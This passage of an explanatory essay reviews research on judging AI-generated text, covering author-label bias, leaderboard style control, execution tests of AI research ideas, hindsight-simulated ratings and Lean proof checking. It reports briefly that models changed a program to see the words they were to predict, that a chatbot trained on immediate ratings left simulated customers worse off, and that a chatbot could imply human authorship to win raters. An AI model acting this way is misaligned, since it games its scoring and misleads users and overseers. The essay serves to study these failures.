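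*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion with haiku. In the study, 144 students in Japan each judged 12 poems, six by prize-winning poets and six by one of six models. When the model was GPT-5, students identified the source correctly 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Students' ratings of a haiku predicted fairly well whether they would attribute it to a person (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but not whether they would be right (0.505).

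Neither study can show whether readers disliked poems because they suspected AI wrote them, or suspected AI because they disliked the poems. To find out, researchers have to assign the author names themselves.

### Swapping the author's name

*The human-authorship halo*, which Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin first posted in 2025, tested how authors' names affect judgments of style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version better matched the named style. Some saw no author's name, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

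| Names shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Raters who judged only the text would have made much the same choices in every row. The difference between the swapped and correct labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels must have caused the difference. Queneau's fame does not explain the models' bias, because they showed a similar bias when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

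The models' stated reasons changed with the labels too. For the version in Cockney dialect, they chose GPT-4's text 23% of the time under the correct labels and 90% under the swapped ones. One model praised the human translator's phonetic spelling for its "deep commitment" to the accent. Another, given the same text labeled as AI-written, called it "nearly incomprehensible". A larger experiment with 14 models compared the arguments that each model made under both sets of labels. The models switched sides in 30% of cases when arguing about whether a text followed the rules, but in only 9% when arguing about clarity.

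One exercise banned the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times and the human translator never used. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with correct labels and 23 of 36 with swapped ones. One model's stated reason was that the text left out the letter "throughout the narrative". People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31), though these numbers are small. When a rule can be checked by counting, it is better to use a program, because labels don't affect its result.

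The experiment was about matching a style, so the bias might be larger or smaller for ratings of depth. Passing the test shows only that a rater ignores the author label. A rater equally impressed by every lyrical paragraph would pass. A developer could train a judge to give the same verdict under both labels without making the verdict any better. Where raters prefer human authors, a chatbot could learn to imply in the text that a human wrote it, perhaps by mentioning a grandmother's kitchen.

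### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Users of public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena vote before they learn which models wrote the answers, but they can still see which answer is longer or has more bold type. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for this, which its developers call style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

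Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in a feature $f$, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning votes. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the strengths and style effects together. LMSYS measured length differences relative to the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between short answers than between long ones.

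Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold type were 0.031 or less. An answer one standard deviation longer therefore had about 28% higher odds of winning ($e^{0.249} \approx 1.28$). Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are always longer by that amount but otherwise similar in style. Subtracting 0.249 from its log-odds of 0.405 leaves 0.156, or a win rate of about 54%.

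After the correction, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2 mini dropped from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), used about 127,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Controlling for length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 models by ten places or more. A simpler correction on the live leaderboard in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

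Large moves like these show that the ranking is sensitive to style, but not that the corrected ranking is better. GPT-5.3 looks more plausible at the top, yet the corrected list still had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with tests of ability that involve no user votes. For the 38 models scored on a broad capabilities index, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full correction lowered it to 0.635. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they could use, though any of these drops could have been due to chance.

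Part of the explanation may be that better models also organize their answers better, in which case the correction removes some real quality. Some of the voting data fit this, since bold type was associated with winning more often for explanations, summaries and advice, but not for translations, where it has little use. The association was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. They may have stopped noticing the formatting, or people who have longer conversations may just ask different questions.

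A developer trying to climb a corrected leaderboard could switch to features the correction doesn't cover, as happens with reward bias substitution. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to Chatbot Arena's controls because newer models seemed more expressive. In the French data, varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than bold type was, even after the full correction. Each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% chance.

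Arena, which now runs the original leaderboard, acknowledges that its corrections are observational and that tone may correlate with quality. Zilinskas and colleagues say that separating tone from quality would require varying an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomized trials.

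## Tests of what an insight lets people do

When a text is restated or relabelled, raters still judge it on first reading. A tester can instead check, for example, whether an experiment the text proposes works, whether people who take its advice end up better off, or whether readers can do something they could not do before. These tests are slower and more expensive, but the text's wording affects the results less.

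### Research ideas before and after the work

In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The ideas were about prompting, the wording of instructions to language models. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how those ideas turned out. They randomly assigned each participating researcher one idea, without telling them whether it came from a human or the AI, and gave them three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. The 43 people who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

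| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four scales. They ended lower on all four, but chance could explain the final differences when each idea is counted once. Most of these differences became significant when every review was counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

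Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that it would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Nearly all reviewers who saw results discussed them, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that earlier reviewers had overlooked. Six AI proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, that were too expensive to run, so the researchers replaced them with automatic scoring. Excluding these six proposals did not change the conclusions.

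The average prediction of effectiveness for human ideas was almost exactly right, but reviewers could not tell which ideas would work. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32, meaning that proposals rated more exciting before tended to be rated less exciting after. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest relationship remains possible.

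Part of the drop may come from how the AI ideas were chosen. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that the AI system generated many ideas and selected among them, while each person contributed only one. Picking the best-looking of many proposals would produce some disappointment no matter who wrote them, just as the best-rated of a hundred texts seems truer than it is. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people write long lists of ideas and selecting from them in the same way.

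The study was small and covered only prompting techniques. The people assigned AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. But reviewers judged both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score.

### Newer models and measured results

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with people carrying out newer models' ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source scored newer models' proposals below human papers from 2026 on most scales. In the earlier experiment, AI ideas had scored higher than human ones when judged as written ideas. But the human work in *IdeaTaste* had already been developed into papers, so it was probably stronger competition. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated and human economics research and found a larger gap in the quality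 of the ideas (2.23 standard deviations) than in their execution (0.90).

Newer models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to design the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight machine learning problems. On the other seven, it was 2.25 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.29). This shows that weak ideas from a 2024 model are poor evidence about what current models can do, but it can't show whether Opus 5.5's ideas looked better than they were, because nobody rated them beforehand.

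Models can also predict some experimental results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, analysed 269 proposed changes to machine learning programs. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured effects. That is far better than the reviewers in the ideation study did, but the task was easier because the models saw the code for each change, and half the changes came from a request to make the program worse, which made the results vary more. All five models tested underestimated large effects.

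Rating an idea's novelty is different from predicting whether it will work. The survey describes a set of machine learning competitions in which rated novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with measured effectiveness. The raters may still have judged novelty correctly, since a novel idea can fail, but a developer who selected ideas for novelty would not have got better results.

Developers can train models on measured results. In *Scientist World* (2026), imitation training raised the median score of a small model's implemented ideas from 41 to 84. Training on the measured outcomes of 1,500 ideas then raised it to 106, about the level of leading models' ideas.

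But measured results are proxies too. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, rewarded a model for ideas that worked when an automated system ran them. The average result improved, but the best result did not, because the model settled on a few simple, easy-to-implement ideas. Early in development, models had also repeatedly changed a program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers rewrote the scoring code to prevent this.

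### Rating advice after its consequences

A rater who has just read some advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences first. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A simulator, which is another language model or a copy of the chatbot, predicts what happens next. It does not see the conversation.
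3. The rater judges the chatbot's help after seeing the predicted outcome.
4. Training proceeds as usual, using these ratings.

The main experiments use an imaginary shop like the one in the researchers' work on the Bullshit Index. A customer who needs a feature, such as 8K resolution, receives a utility of

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they buy nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if the product has it} \end{cases}$$

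where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of a suitable product and $p_{\text{paid}}$ is the price the customer paid. Someone who pays \$1,250 for an 8K television when another 8K set costs \$1,000 gets 0.8.

In training, a larger language model played both the customer and the rater. A version of Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, meaning that the simulated customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The version trained on hindsight ratings had a lower average satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

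Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama 3, each trained in one of the two ways, and told those who bought something whether it met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
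| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a company that asked for ratings at the end of each conversation could not have told which one was giving better advice.

An inaccurate simulator can still help. When the chatbot's own model served as the simulator, utility after training was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by overselling a product, because the simulator is never given the conversation.

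This protects the simulator from persuasion, but not from its own errors. Suppose it wrongly predicts that confronting a relative nearly always ends a family quarrel. A chatbot that recommends confrontation will then get good ratings, and training will make that advice more common. This happens even if the chatbot persuades no one of anything false, because the simulator already makes that mistake.

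The simulation may also persuade the rater through good writing. In the shop, it mostly has to report whether a television has a feature. For a question about leaving a job, it might produce a story in which the user wakes up on a Monday six months later feeling free, and the rater would be responding to fiction. A developer could reduce this risk by having the simulator report plain facts, such as income and hours worked, and by comparing a sample of its predictions with what happened to real people.

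### What readers can do afterwards

A text can also change how readers think, and one way to test this is to give them a problem that the text did not solve. For example, people could read one of the two answers about sleep and then advise a friend who has just started working nights. Someone who read the practical answer might suggest getting up at a fixed hour, even if that is three in the afternoon, and avoiding coffee in the second half of the shift. It is hard to see what advice someone could draw from the lyrical answer.

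Another test is to ask for an explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil did this. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

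Part of the drop in confidence may come from people misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want to know which button to press. A person who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may mean that they can use one. Testers should therefore score the explanation as well as the change in the reader's confidence.

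A third test is whether people can make accurate predictions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Chromik and colleagues, who showed people explanations of an AI system's decisions. People felt that they understood the system but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. People were about equally satisfied with the automated agents that gave them, but on a later test their average error was 2.52 after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none.

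Studies of learning from chatbots give mixed results. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people each use one of four AI assistants to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Users of the standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Users of an assistant that gave hints learned the most. The groups were small. The study also compared the assistants only with one another, so it does not show that people would have learned more without AI.

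Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did make that comparison. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly chosen to be allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The students also estimated how much AI had helped or would have helped them. The estimates were close to the measured effect among students allowed to use AI and too high among the rest.

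This counts against the idea that AI text generally leaves people with a false sense of having learned. But individual students could still have misjudged how much they had learned even though the average was accurate, just as reviewers could predict the average effectiveness of human ideas without knowing which would work. How students used AI may also matter. Those who mostly had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. They made up only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, and they chose to use AI that way.

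Testers can apply the same approach to a text without recruiting readers. The survey on automated research describes a test in which a language model answered questions using only passages from a generated literature review. One system's reviews scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 on topic-specific questions. A rival system's reviews scored 4.20 for content and 3.19 on the questions. This kind of test favors reviews that contain answers, but it can't show whether a human reader would remember them.

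### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on readers' impressions. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. De Moura, who created the language, notes in *Lean* (2026) that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a process in which an AI system translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, a separate checker verifies it, and human mathematicians add an explanation.

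The proof assistant Lean will accept a correct proof of Liouville's theorem and reject a faulty proof of its reverse, whether the accompanying explanation is dull, confusing or beautiful. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result.

AI companies have started to publish such proofs with their results. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each of the ten solutions came with a Lean certificate. Readers need another way to check results that come without one.

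Lean checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the theorem in the English text. For convenience, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so Lean will accept a proof that $1/0 = 0$. Someone who did not know the definition might mistake this for a remarkable discovery. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

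A correct proof can also fail to give anyone insight. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin made minor corrections and verified the proof using Lean, a proof assistant, without fully understanding it. This established that the theorem was true, but people still had to work out why.

### Checks for advice, strategy and philosophy

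Other fields have no kernel, but they have slower and less reliable ways to check a claim.

| Field | Possible check | Cost | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Formal proof | Low once someone has written the code | Usually short | Almost none |
| Machine learning | Running the experiment | Computing time or skilled labour | Hours to months | Moderate |
| Advice | Comparing people who received different advice | Hundreds of participants | Weeks to years | High |
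| Strategy | Scoring dated predictions | Low | Months to years | Very high |
| Philosophy | Expert criticism and new cases | Expert time | Days to decades | High, often with no agreed answer |

Waiting for results can be expensive, even in machine learning. Si and colleagues paid the people in the ideation study \$20 an hour plus \$600 for finishing, or roughly \$2,700 for each idea before computing costs and reviews. For the same money, a developer could buy about 2,700 comparisons of proposals at a dollar each. But if those comparisons barely predict results, buying more of them won't help much.

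The main problem with testing advice is noise. If the practical answer about sleep improved people's sleep by a fifth of a standard deviation more than the lyrical one, a trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer couldn't run such a trial for every answer, but it could randomly give users one of two versions of a chatbot and ask them a month later how things had gone, which would average the results over thousands of questions. Many users would not reply, and those who did might be the ones for whom things had gone well.

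Strategists make fewer decisions, and luck affects each one. If one adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time, there is about a one-in-four chance that the better adviser will have fewer successes after ten decisions each. A company can learn more by asking for predictions along the way, such as whether a rival will cut its prices by June. An adviser who can't turn an insight into such a prediction may still be right, but the company has little reason to pay for the insight.

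Philosophers can use formal checks for part of their work. Suppose someone argues that every choice has a cause, and that if every choice has a cause, nobody chooses freely. A proof checker would confirm that the conclusion, that nobody chooses freely, follows from these premises. But it can't settle whether the premises are true or what "freely" means, and philosophers disagree about both. Critics paid to find a flaw can test the premises more rigorously than raters asked for a first impression, although the critics may never agree.

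Readers can also apply a philosophical idea to new cases. People who have learned what a deepity is should be able to take an unfamiliar slogan, such as "Everything happens for a reason", and separate the trivial reading (events have causes) from the remarkable one (events serve a purpose). A tester could compare their answers with those of people who had read something equally impressive on another subject. There is no obvious comparable task for the line about clarity being confusion that has learned to stand still.

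A false idea can pass a test of this kind if it happens to lead to good decisions in the cases tested. The belief that foul air caused disease helped persuade London to build the sewers that later kept cholera out of much of its drinking water. But in the late 1840s, the same belief had led officials to flush the city's cesspools into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank.
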